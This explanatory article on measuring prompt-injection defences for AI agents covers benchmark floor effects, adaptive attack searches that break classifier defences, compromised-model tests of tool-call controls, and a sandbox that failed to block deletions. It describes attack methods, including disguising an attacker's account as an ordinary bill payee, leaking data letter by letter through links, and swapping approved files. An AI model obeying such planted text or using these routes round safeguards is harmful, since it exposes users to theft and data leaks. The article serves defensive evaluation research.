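In a separate test, an attacker model revised its text for up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 AgentDojo cases against the undefended agent and in none of the 30 against PACE-P. Attacks succeeded often enough without the defense for the test to detect a large benefit, and it found one. The true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 9.5% by a one-sided bound, or 11.4% by the two-sided interval that Li and colleagues report. They drew the 30 cases from the 375, out of AgentDojo's original 629, in which PACE's permission check would refuse the attacker's call. The result doesn't cover the other 254, where the user's request would permit the call and another check would have to stop it.

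### How often current models resist without a control

Floor effects become more common as developers train models to ignore planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are close to the 2.83% in the earlier calculation, so a test with 100 attacks per arm would rarely detect the effect of even a perfect control.

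Yet in the PACE experiments, between 99% and 100% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the undefended Luna. The two tests used different attacks and environments, which could explain some of the gap. But Choi and colleagues found that only 0.2% of AgentDojo's instruction injections succeeded against the older GPT-5.2, and the PACE result would mean that an agent that completed 74% of its ordinary tasks achieved nearly every attacker goal. A surprisingly high baseline attack success rate needs the same inspection of logs and scoring as a surprisingly low one, because it makes every control look more effective.

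The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the test may have included safeguards outside the model. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

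Digital Applied (2026) cites a still lower figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the report on the model's pre-release tests. Adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time. At that rate, a company would need about 1,900 independent attacks in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a control that blocks every attack, so a benchmark with AgentDojo's 949 cases would be too small.

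Results for one kind of task don't carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards had no measurable effect in the coding test because the success rate was already zero without them, but in the graphical interface they lowered it by more than 20 percentage points over 200 attempts.

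Companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which may resist more of these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same is true of an injection test in which no attack succeeds. In one adaptive experiment, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo's Workspace tasks under any condition, but some attacks did succeed in other settings of the same benchmark.

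Developers also combine their protections, which makes the effect of each one harder to measure. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success falls to about zero when Opus 5's training is combined with injection detectors and Auto Mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code. A company that added its own control to that combination would probably measure no successful attacks either with or without it. Removing one of the existing layers could also show no effect, as long as the others still stopped every attack in the test.

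## What changes when the attacker adapts to the defence

Suppose a company tests a filter that removes suspicious text from incoming mail. Of 100 planted emails, 30 succeed without the filter and none succeed with it. The success rate without the filter is high enough to avoid a floor effect, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the company has tested only those 100 emails, and an attacker whose email fails can write another.

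Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a planted text *x* would make the undefended agent do harm, and *b*(*x*) the probability that it gets past the defence. A benchmark averages *p*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) over a fixed list of texts, while an attacker looks for the text with the largest product. The mail company's null result left *b* unknown because *p* was zero. A good score gives *b* only for the texts on the list, and the attacker can use others. A good score can therefore mislead as badly as a null result, because the company may trust the filter and give the agent more access.

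### Twelve defences that had scored well

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
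| Prompting: mark untrusted text, repeat the request or add a protective prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training: teach the model to resist known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: a separate model flags hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Secret knowledge: a hidden check the attacker supposedly doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

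On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2%. RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so results for them are limited evidence about agents that read mail from strangers.

All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the most promising candidates. One version uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third has a language model rewrite earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

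Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. They used different benchmarks and chose an attack to suit each defence, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

None of the twelve defences restricts the agent's tools, separates privileges or tracks where data came from. MELON comes closest, because it compares the tool calls from two runs, one with the user's request and one without. But both sets of calls come from a model that has read the attacker's text, and the search found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against defences that depend on how a model interprets text, but it didn't test the controls described in earlier sections.

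### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information in AutoDojo. It receives only how often each planted text succeeds, not which defence is running. In each round, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new text. AutoDojo tests this text on every user request that would lead the defended agent to read it, then adds the number of successes to the list. After six rounds, it keeps the best new text.

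Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out Workspace because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases, so the search would have had little to learn from. These are the results on GPT-4o-mini for seven of the defences:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
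|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard is a classifier that looks for injected instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the fixed attack put an explicit command in the bill. PIGuard removed the command. AutoDojo's attack instead looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard found nothing to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

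On the other four models, AutoDojo raised attack success against PIGuard from zero to between 0.8% and 10.5%. These rates are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, but their search had access to the classifier's confidence score, while AutoDojo's attacker had only six rounds and needed one text that worked for many requests. A company could reasonably treat the lower rates as what a low-effort attack can achieve and the 71% as a warning about a determined attacker.

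In the AutoDojo paper's full results for GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attack did not raise its success rate against Progent, CaMeL or ROPE. The paper's summary chart covers five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate very low on that model, and Progent is the only one of the five for which the rate did not rise. ROPE blocks a sensitive argument if its value came from untrusted content. Some of AutoDojo's developers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

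Progent's result was less clear on other models. The success rate of attacks against it rose from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2.8% to 4.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from zero to 0.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences are small and come from single runs. They may also understate what an attacker could do, because Ma and colleagues searched for attacks with a cheaper model writing Progent's rules, then tested those attacks with GPT-4o writing the rules.

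AutoDojo can also score below the fixed attack, as it did against Progent (7.7% versus 8.2%), because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new text. A real attacker could keep the old text whenever it worked better, so the lower score doesn't mean that adapting made the attacker weaker.

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate overall, at most 1.8% on any model, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models. All the successful attacks against it were in the travel setting. AgentDojo can count a quoted hotel review as a successful attack, which might explain some of them.

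The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on every model when the attacker adapted, though it never exceeded 9.0%. DRIFT uses a language model at run time to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past that part of it, as with a filter.

### Requests that leave the action open

The user's request also affects how easily an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much outside text determines what the agent does. The table gives AutoDojo's success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

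| What the user specifies | Example | Attack cases | No defence | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and its details | Change my address to the one given here | 127 | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| The action only | Pay the bill in this file | 238 | 60.5% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Neither | Do everything on my online to-do list | 24 | 79.2% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The order was the same under the fixed attack with no defence. When an agent is supposed to find its next task in a document, an additional task there is less suspicious, and the attacker can write it as ordinary data.

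The evidence for the vaguest requests is limited because the 24 cases come from only four user requests, three in Slack and one in banking. Most of the fully specified cases are in the travel setting, where users often want only a recommendation, so some of the gap could come from differences between the settings. But banking includes all three kinds of request, and AutoDojo's success rates there followed the same order on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks require replanning, the order held in two of the three settings.

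Progent and DRIFT don't show the same steep rise. Ma and colleagues explain that for many open-ended requests, these defences allow only tools that read information. This blocks injected payments, but also payments that are really on the user's list.

With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 46.7% without a defence, yet 12.7% of AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded. In the benchmark's daily-life setting, the agent with Progent completed 5% of ordinary tasks, and 28.5% of attacks succeeded. A defence can therefore prevent an agent from doing most of its ordinary work and still leave it with permissions that an attacker can exploit.

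### Attacks on the model that writes Progent's rules

Shi and colleagues had little success with adaptive attacks on Progent that targeted its policy writer, the language model that writes and updates the rules. They added a conditional instruction addressed to this model, asked it to permit the tools the attack needed, and used an automated attack search called AgentVigil.

Part of Progent's update process makes these attacks harder. The policy writer first decides whether a tool call might require new rules, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and proposes an update only if it decides that new rules might be needed. Text in the result can therefore influence the content of an update but not the decision to consider one.

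Narisetty and colleagues, at a company that builds agent security tools, tried a similar attack on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they used both as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive text disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They ran every condition three times.

| Setting | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
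|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one against Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise may have made the text less forceful, so that it lost more influence over the agent than it gained over the policy writer. They could have tested this explanation by running the adaptive attack against the undefended agent, but they didn't. If the attack had also failed there, its failure against Progent would be little evidence of how well Progent works.

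Workspace shows a floor effect. In the run examined, the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it, although it could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. Without Workspace, the three attack averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Narisetty and colleagues caution that they used only eight user tasks per setting and one adaptive template. They didn't test attacks that used the model's internal calculations or attacks that used only the tools the agent was already allowed to use. They conclude that the result is consistent with deterministic checks being harder to beat, but doesn't establish that they are.

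Their results are close to those of Shi and colleagues, for whom they report adaptive attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Neither experiment had a careful person reviewing expansions, so the low rates depended partly on how well the model that wrote the policy resisted manipulation. A better attack on that model could raise the rates even if the code that enforces the rules had no faults.

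### Why a deterministic check is a different target

Classifiers failed under adaptive attack, and results on fixed attacks are weak evidence for architectures too. A low score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks proves no more about CaMeL than it did about PIGuard. But the classifiers' failure is a poor basis for predicting that architectures will also fail, because an attacker faces a different problem against an architecture.

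To beat a classifier, an attacker needs a text that the classifier accepts and the agent obeys. There are endless possible texts, and the attacker can keep searching. A deterministic check on tool calls doesn't read the text. If the mail reader has no sending tool, *b*(*x*) is zero for every text *x*. The attacker then has to do the harm through an allowed action, change the policy or the facts the policy uses, or find a bug or an unprotected route.

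*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations for protecting secrets stored in a model's prompt. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can still fail if its rule is wrong. The line check that Singh and Srinivasa tested was also ordinary code, but it missed secrets that the agent had encoded.

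The policy can be wrong even if no attacker influences it. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) built an agent on a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly revising a whole draft. At each revision, their system restricts the tool names and arguments to those the policy allows. No adaptive attack succeeded when correct policies were fixed in advance. Cardei and colleagues also let a language model choose the policies from the user's trusted request, but they report zero success for adaptive attacks in that setup only on the condition that the model chooses accurately.

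Attackers can also still exploit actions that the policy allows. AutoDojo changes the wording of an attack but keeps the attacker's goal fixed. A real attacker who can't get money sent to a new account might instead try to inflate a legitimate refund.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases around goals of this kind. In one, the user tells the agent to settle a dispute using the shop's order record, which supports a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the amount at $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that merely permits refunds doesn't help. Across the benchmark, 17.0% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 15.4% with a defence that checked calls against a tool policy.

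That near-null result is informative because the attacks worked, and the policy mostly allowed the calls the attacks needed. A dataflow rule could require the refund amount to come from the order record, but someone would have to write that rule and label the record correctly.

*INFUSE* (2026) also found no measurable security benefit from versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted for agents that run shell commands, but a defence inside the model did help. The CaMeL version kept the idea of a fixed policy on permissions and data but left out the full interpreter and quarantined model. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, so it doesn't refute the original designs. The result does show that a developer can adopt the principle of a deterministic gate and still get little protection.

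## Testing the control as if the model were already compromised

Even the best attack search tests a control on tool calls only when an attack gets the model to request something harmful. In a compromised-model test, an engineer skips that step by replacing the model with a short script that issues the harmful call directly, then checks whether the harm occurs. For the mail company, one scripted call under each arrangement would show the difference that 100 planted emails missed. The script would act as the reader and try to send a fake login code to an outside address. The mail would arrive under the old arrangement but not under the new one, because the new one gives the reader no sending tool.

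### Splitting the risk in two

The earlier formula, *p* × *b*, applies to each harmful call *c* separately. If the agent issues at most one harmful call per run, the risk from tool calls is the sum of *p*(*c*) × *b*(*c*) over all harmful calls. The design argument is only that every *b*(*c*) is zero, so a test in which the model never issues a harmful call can't confirm or refute it.

The first factor, how often the model issues the call, is hard to estimate. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports how often models on 29 services called a file-deletion tool across 50 prompts. The average was 1.21% under the scoring rule chosen before the data came in, 12.9% under a looser rule chosen afterwards, and 20.2% if every delete call counted.

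*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) tests a control that checks an agent's actions before they run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request whether the control was on or off, so the floor effect hid any difference the control made. Fokou then bypassed the models and sent 280 harmful calls straight to the control, a method Fokou calls Assume-Compromise Evaluation. With the control off, all 280 went through. The default settings blocked 277, and the strictest settings blocked all 280 but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions.

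An attacker who controls the model can choose one of the three calls on Fokou's list that work, so the default result should not be read as *b* = 1.1%. Fokou had also already repaired the policy before getting these results, adding rules and 17 new patterns for dangerous commands after early runs showed that no rule protected certain credential files and system paths. Testing new cases might reveal more gaps. A language model made the decision on 73 of the 280 calls, so for that part of the control an attacker can search for persuasive wording, as with any classifier.

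Engineers sometimes also multiply the miss rates of several controls in a row, which works only if the controls fail independently. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2% because they tended to fail on the same actions. No attacker adapted to the controls in this experiment, but one who did would look for actions that every control misses.

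### Eight invariants and 18 scripted violations

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) uses a more systematic set of scripted requests, built around eight invariants, which are properties that should hold whatever requests the model sends. The invariants apply to agents that reach their tools through servers using the Model Context Protocol or a similar protocol.

| Invariant | Example of a violation |
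|---|---|
| A tool's description grants no permissions | A description says to forward a secret, and the system treats that as authority |
| An approval counts only if a matching permission exists | Someone clicks "yes" to a delivery that no permission covers |
| The control checks the resource the tool will really use | The caller names one note and the tool opens another |
| A permission belongs to a particular caller | One caller uses a permission given to another |
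| A permission is limited in scope and time | A caller uses one that has expired |
| Labelled data goes only to destinations that accept it | Personal data reaches a destination that doesn't accept it |
| Every refusal leaves a record of that attempt | The log contains only an earlier attempt |
| Requests and approvals are valid only in their own context | A caller uses a single-use approval twice |

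A script issued 18 requests that violated these invariants and ran 25 legitimate workflows, including some that a crude control would refuse, such as reading a colleague's note with their permission. Liu judged success by what was actually written, delivered or disclosed, and scored the logs separately.

| Configuration | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
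| Connection checks, with an operator who approves requests | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection checks, with an operator who declines risky requests | 3 of 18, 1 inconclusive | 14 of 25 |
| HCP, a central runtime that enforces all eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| A separate gateway that enforces all eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

HCP and the gateway share no policy or runtime code, so their agreement suggests that the protection comes from the checks and not from one program's architecture. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the eight invariants are enough, because Liu wrote the invariants, both implementations and the test cases, and test cases derived from the invariants can't reveal that one is missing.

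### Witness cases for hidden checks

To find out what each check in HCP contributed, Liu removed 16 of them one at a time, each in its own copy of the source code, and ran all 43 cases on every copy. Nine of the removals let at least one more attack succeed. Removing the check for a matching permission let six attacks succeed. The other seven removals let no additional attacks succeed, which could suggest those checks were unnecessary.

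But another check may have stopped the same attacks, as happened when the PACE researchers switched off one part of their system at a time. Liu therefore wrote witness cases, which are requests designed to satisfy every check except one. In one case, the caller's hint about which note it wants conflicts with the note the tool will open. HCP normally ignores the hint and checks permissions for the note that will be opened. With that check removed, HCP used the hint instead, and the caller read a note without permission. None of the 18 original attacks was blocked by this check alone.

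Witness cases showed an effect for six of the seven checks. The seventh, the audit log, records attempts but does not block them, so removing it left the attack count unchanged but eliminated the evidence an investigator would need.

One of the seven also shows that an attack can fail without being blocked. When Liu removed the approval step, three cases became inconclusive because they needed an approval request to start and the system never issued one. Counting them as blocked would have credited the weakened system with stopping attacks that never took place.

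### The same controls with live models

Liu also ran both controls with real models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The planted text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never attempted the attacker's goal. Without a control, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached four attacker goals, including transferring money to the attacker and sending a colleague a phishing link. With a control, it made ten calls aimed at attacker goals, seven under the gateway and three under HCP, and the controls blocked all ten.

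The drop from four goals to zero is not statistically significant, since it comes from only three tasks. The ten blocked calls, from five sessions, are also a small sample, but they show the controls refusing calls that a real model chose, which the scripted cases could not show. A follow-up with three other models and 24 new tasks added no evidence on this point, because no model attempted the attacker's goal in 209 conclusive cases, even when there was no control. The attacker could revise its text once in these tests.

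The live runs were more informative about utility. Without an attack, the undefended agents in the follow-up completed 68 of 69 tasks, compared with 60 of 68 under the gateway and 59 of 67 under HCP. Liu derived the permissions from AgentDojo's solutions, so an agent that gave a calendar event a different title could be refused. A company's policy writer would have no such solutions to work from and might do better or worse.

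Neither control tracks data once the agent has read it. On real tool servers, both blocked writes to a file the agent had no permission for, but both let the agent send a secret as ordinary text to a permitted file or web address. Liu could prevent this by giving the agent a handle (a reference to the stored secret) instead of the secret itself. That didn't help if the agent already knew the secret from elsewhere or the secret was mislabeled. Liu also assumes that the adapters connecting HCP to its tools aren't malicious, because a malicious one would run inside the same program as the control and could alter it.

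### A simulated sandbox and a real one

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* applies the same approach to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. One component proposes an action, a gate checks it, another component carries it out, and an auditor reviews the record. The tests assume that the attacker has taken over the agent. They include the 117 disguised commands described earlier and attacks on approvals, such as getting a harmless file approved and replacing its contents before it runs.

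| Controls | Disguised commands that got through | Approval attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | 43.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 61.3% |
| With a check of the file's contents before it runs | 30.8% | 90.3% |
| With an operating-system sandbox as well | 7.7% | 90.3% |

The file check compares a digest, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one recorded at approval. Disguising a command doesn't change an approved file, so a test that used only disguised commands would make the check look useless. The sandbox shows the reverse pattern, with a large effect on disguised commands and none on approval attacks.

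The 7.7% came from a simulation of the sandbox, so the study also sent 94 of the commands to an agent inside the real one. Of the 66 that properly tested the sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates were close only by coincidence. The simulation had also predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but the five that did were all different ones.

The simulation wrongly assumed that a sandbox that refuses writes to a location will also refuse deletions there. The real sandbox refused writes everywhere outside the agent's workspace, but it refused deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. A command to delete a decoy file on another drive succeeded without warning. Three of the other four effects were deletions inside the workspace, and the last was unclear because the agent's own temporary files had interfered. So there was one real escape, and no proof or test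 that used the simulation would have found it.

The real sandbox still blocked many commands. In 88 paired runs, turning it off allowed 45 commands to run that it had refused, and no command ran only with the sandbox on.

Running the attacks also uncovered four programming defects that design review had missed. In an early version, the gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file it would run, and two of seven file-swapping attacks deleted a decoy. Another defect made two kinds of request fail every time. The system recorded these failures as refusals, so the bug looked like stricter security. Such a test needs legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a control that fails on every request will also block every attack.

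Such tests can do damage. During one run without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation over a network path and deleted a protected file. It is safer to run them on a disposable machine with decoy files. The study used one computer and one operating system, so its percentages may not apply to other computers or operating systems.

### How proof and testing have divided the work before

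Long before AI agents existed, security engineers designed systems on the assumption that parts of them would be compromised. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, once handled all network traffic in a process with full control of the machine, so one bug could give an attacker that same control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An unprivileged process handles network traffic, and a small monitor performs the few operations that need special rights. The unprivileged process can request a digital signature from the monitor, for example, but never receives the private key.

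To assess OpenSSH's split into privileged and unprivileged processes, its designers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the unprivileged process and worked out what the attacker could then do. They also examined five real vulnerabilities. One was in an outside compression library, where no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it, and some came to light only after they had built the new version. In each case, the split would have kept the attacker from gaining full control of the machine. This is better evidence than a list of invented attacks, although the designers analyzed the attacks rather than rerunning them.

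Provos and colleagues also measured how much code still had to be trusted. About 68% of the lines, including libraries, now ran without special rights. If bugs are spread evenly, roughly two-thirds would no longer give an attacker those rights. The remaining third of the code needed careful review, particularly the part of the monitor that receives requests, since a compromised process would attack that next. A company could do a similar count for its agent, treating the model and everything it can influence as untrusted.

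A proof can make the trusted part more reliable, but testing is still necessary. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code, including CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Six of CompCert's errors were in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though a later tool caught the invalid output. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages in about six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler.

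Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of code connecting the proved part to the network and disk, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in the specifications. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. One system relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but real networks sometimes do. Another separated commands with line breaks but didn't distinguish these from line breaks in a client's input, so one request could contain several commands. The data injections that Choi and colleagues tried on agents exploit much the same confusion between data and commands.

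Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these boundaries that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They also disabled pieces of proved code to see whether the proof would fail. In one system they switched off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the proof still passed, so the specification did not require duplicates to be discarded. Liu's removals test a test suite in the same way, since if every test still passes after a check is removed, none of them depended on it.

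An agent's weak points are therefore likely to be where a proved or carefully reviewed control meets the rest of the system, such as the code that labels incoming data, the connections to tools, and the description of what each tool does. CaMeL's lost labels were a bug of this kind.

### Tests for the five premises

The mail company could test each premise of its design argument with scripts and a fake login code, without having to get a model to do anything.

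- Routes: Give a script every tool the component has and try to get the code out by any means, including web requests, calendar invitations and read receipts. Check what reaches an outside server and mailbox that the company controls.
- Mediation: Issue the same forbidden call directly, through each plug-in and through the other component, and look for the control's decision each time. Then take the control offline, which should stop the calls and not let them through unchecked.
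- Tampering: Using only what an outsider or a compromised model could do, try to add an address to the address book, change a label, swap an approved file and reuse an old approval.
- Policy: Send calls that fall just inside and just outside the rules, together with ordinary work. Include permitted recipients with forbidden contents, such as the login code addressed to the supplier.
- Code: Remove each check from a copy of the system and confirm that at least one test then fails. If none does, write a witness case. Send malformed and random calls as well, and run everything again on the installed system after each update.

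## How to weigh the argument against the evidence

The mail company could have a design argument for removing the reader's sending tool, scripted tests that support the argument, and a benchmark in which the removal made no difference. Engineers who accept all three can still disagree about whether to keep the control, because they trust arguments and measurements to different degrees.

### The case for structure first

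Willison says that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. They would soon break into websites whose protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time. CaMeL's designers similarly say, in a passage Willison quotes, that their security comes "not through model training techniques but through principled system design".

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to get a secret out of it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, accepted that training had made such attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might yet get through.

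One objection is that deterministic rules fail too. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. This restriction was meant to stop planted text from making Claude put private data into an address. Ayush Paul got around it by building a site whose links let Claude spell out private facts letter by letter, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer.

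Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following those links. The best reply to the objection is that fixing a gap in a rule like this can often close a whole route of attack, whereas training a classifier to catch one wording leaves the attacker free to try others. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop this way, through counterexamples, as Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. But a developer who has closed one gap still doesn't know how many remain.

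Structure also has drawbacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that formal limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible. The limits can also be hard to write. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits he hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

### The case for measured benefit first

If no test result can count against a control, its defenders may be defending something useless. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) traces this problem to the fact that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still happen.

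No observation can refute the claim that a control is necessary, because that would require a secure system that lacks the control, and nobody can identify a system as secure. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a control is sufficient. New attacks can therefore give reasons to add measures, but nothing gives a reason to remove any, so the list can only "ratchet upward". Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts, with passwords of ordinary strength, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

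Evidence that a control works can also support the claim that agents need it, so it's easy to slip from one claim to the other. Cheng and Tsao found that separating the reader from the actor stopped nearly all the attacks they tried, and they recommend privilege separation as a "baseline security requirement" for agents that handle untrusted content. Their experiment supports the claim that separation works against those attacks, but it can't show that every such agent needs it.

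Milder claims, such as "this control improves security", have the same problem. Herley gives three reasons why a useful measure might show no effect. It may matter only in an event that hasn't happened, as lifeboats matter only if the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that detecting an effect would take millions of observations. These explanations are reasonable, and versions of them apply to the mail company's 100 failed attacks. But an engineer who can always use one of them to explain the lack of an effect will never have to give up a control.

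Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the mail company, the condition could be that the reader tries to send a message to an outside address. A compromised-model test creates that condition directly. If the message arrives both with and without the control, the claim is false.

That answers only half the objection, because the test doesn't show how often the condition occurs. An eight-character password withstands more guesses than a six-digit PIN, but it prevents theft only if someone tries to guess it. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident.

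Measurement can also justify dropping a control, if someone runs the right comparison. Many coding agents ask the user to approve each risky command. In a study that Willison describes, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use such an agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most plans. Willison doubts defences that rely on AI but agrees that this one is better than constant requests for approval.

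The weakness of this position is that a measurement covers only the attacks somebody tried. An outside firm tried 720 times, across 72 scenarios, to inject instructions into Claude models running in auto mode, and never succeeded. Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It got the agent to unpack an archive and run code that quietly loaded one of the attacker's files. The model didn't follow any planted instruction, so the 720 attempts hadn't tested this kind of attack.

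Advocates of adaptive evaluation would argue for better tests, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke most of twelve defences that had scored well. But a better test has the same limit, because it can't show that a stronger attack would fail. When their own adaptive attack failed against Progent, Narisetty and colleagues were careful not to conclude that a stronger one would fail too.

### The case for stronger models and several layers

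OpenAI doesn't expect either approach to eliminate prompt injection, which it says is, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI finds deterministic guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks and countering them quickly can greatly reduce the risk. It wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague".

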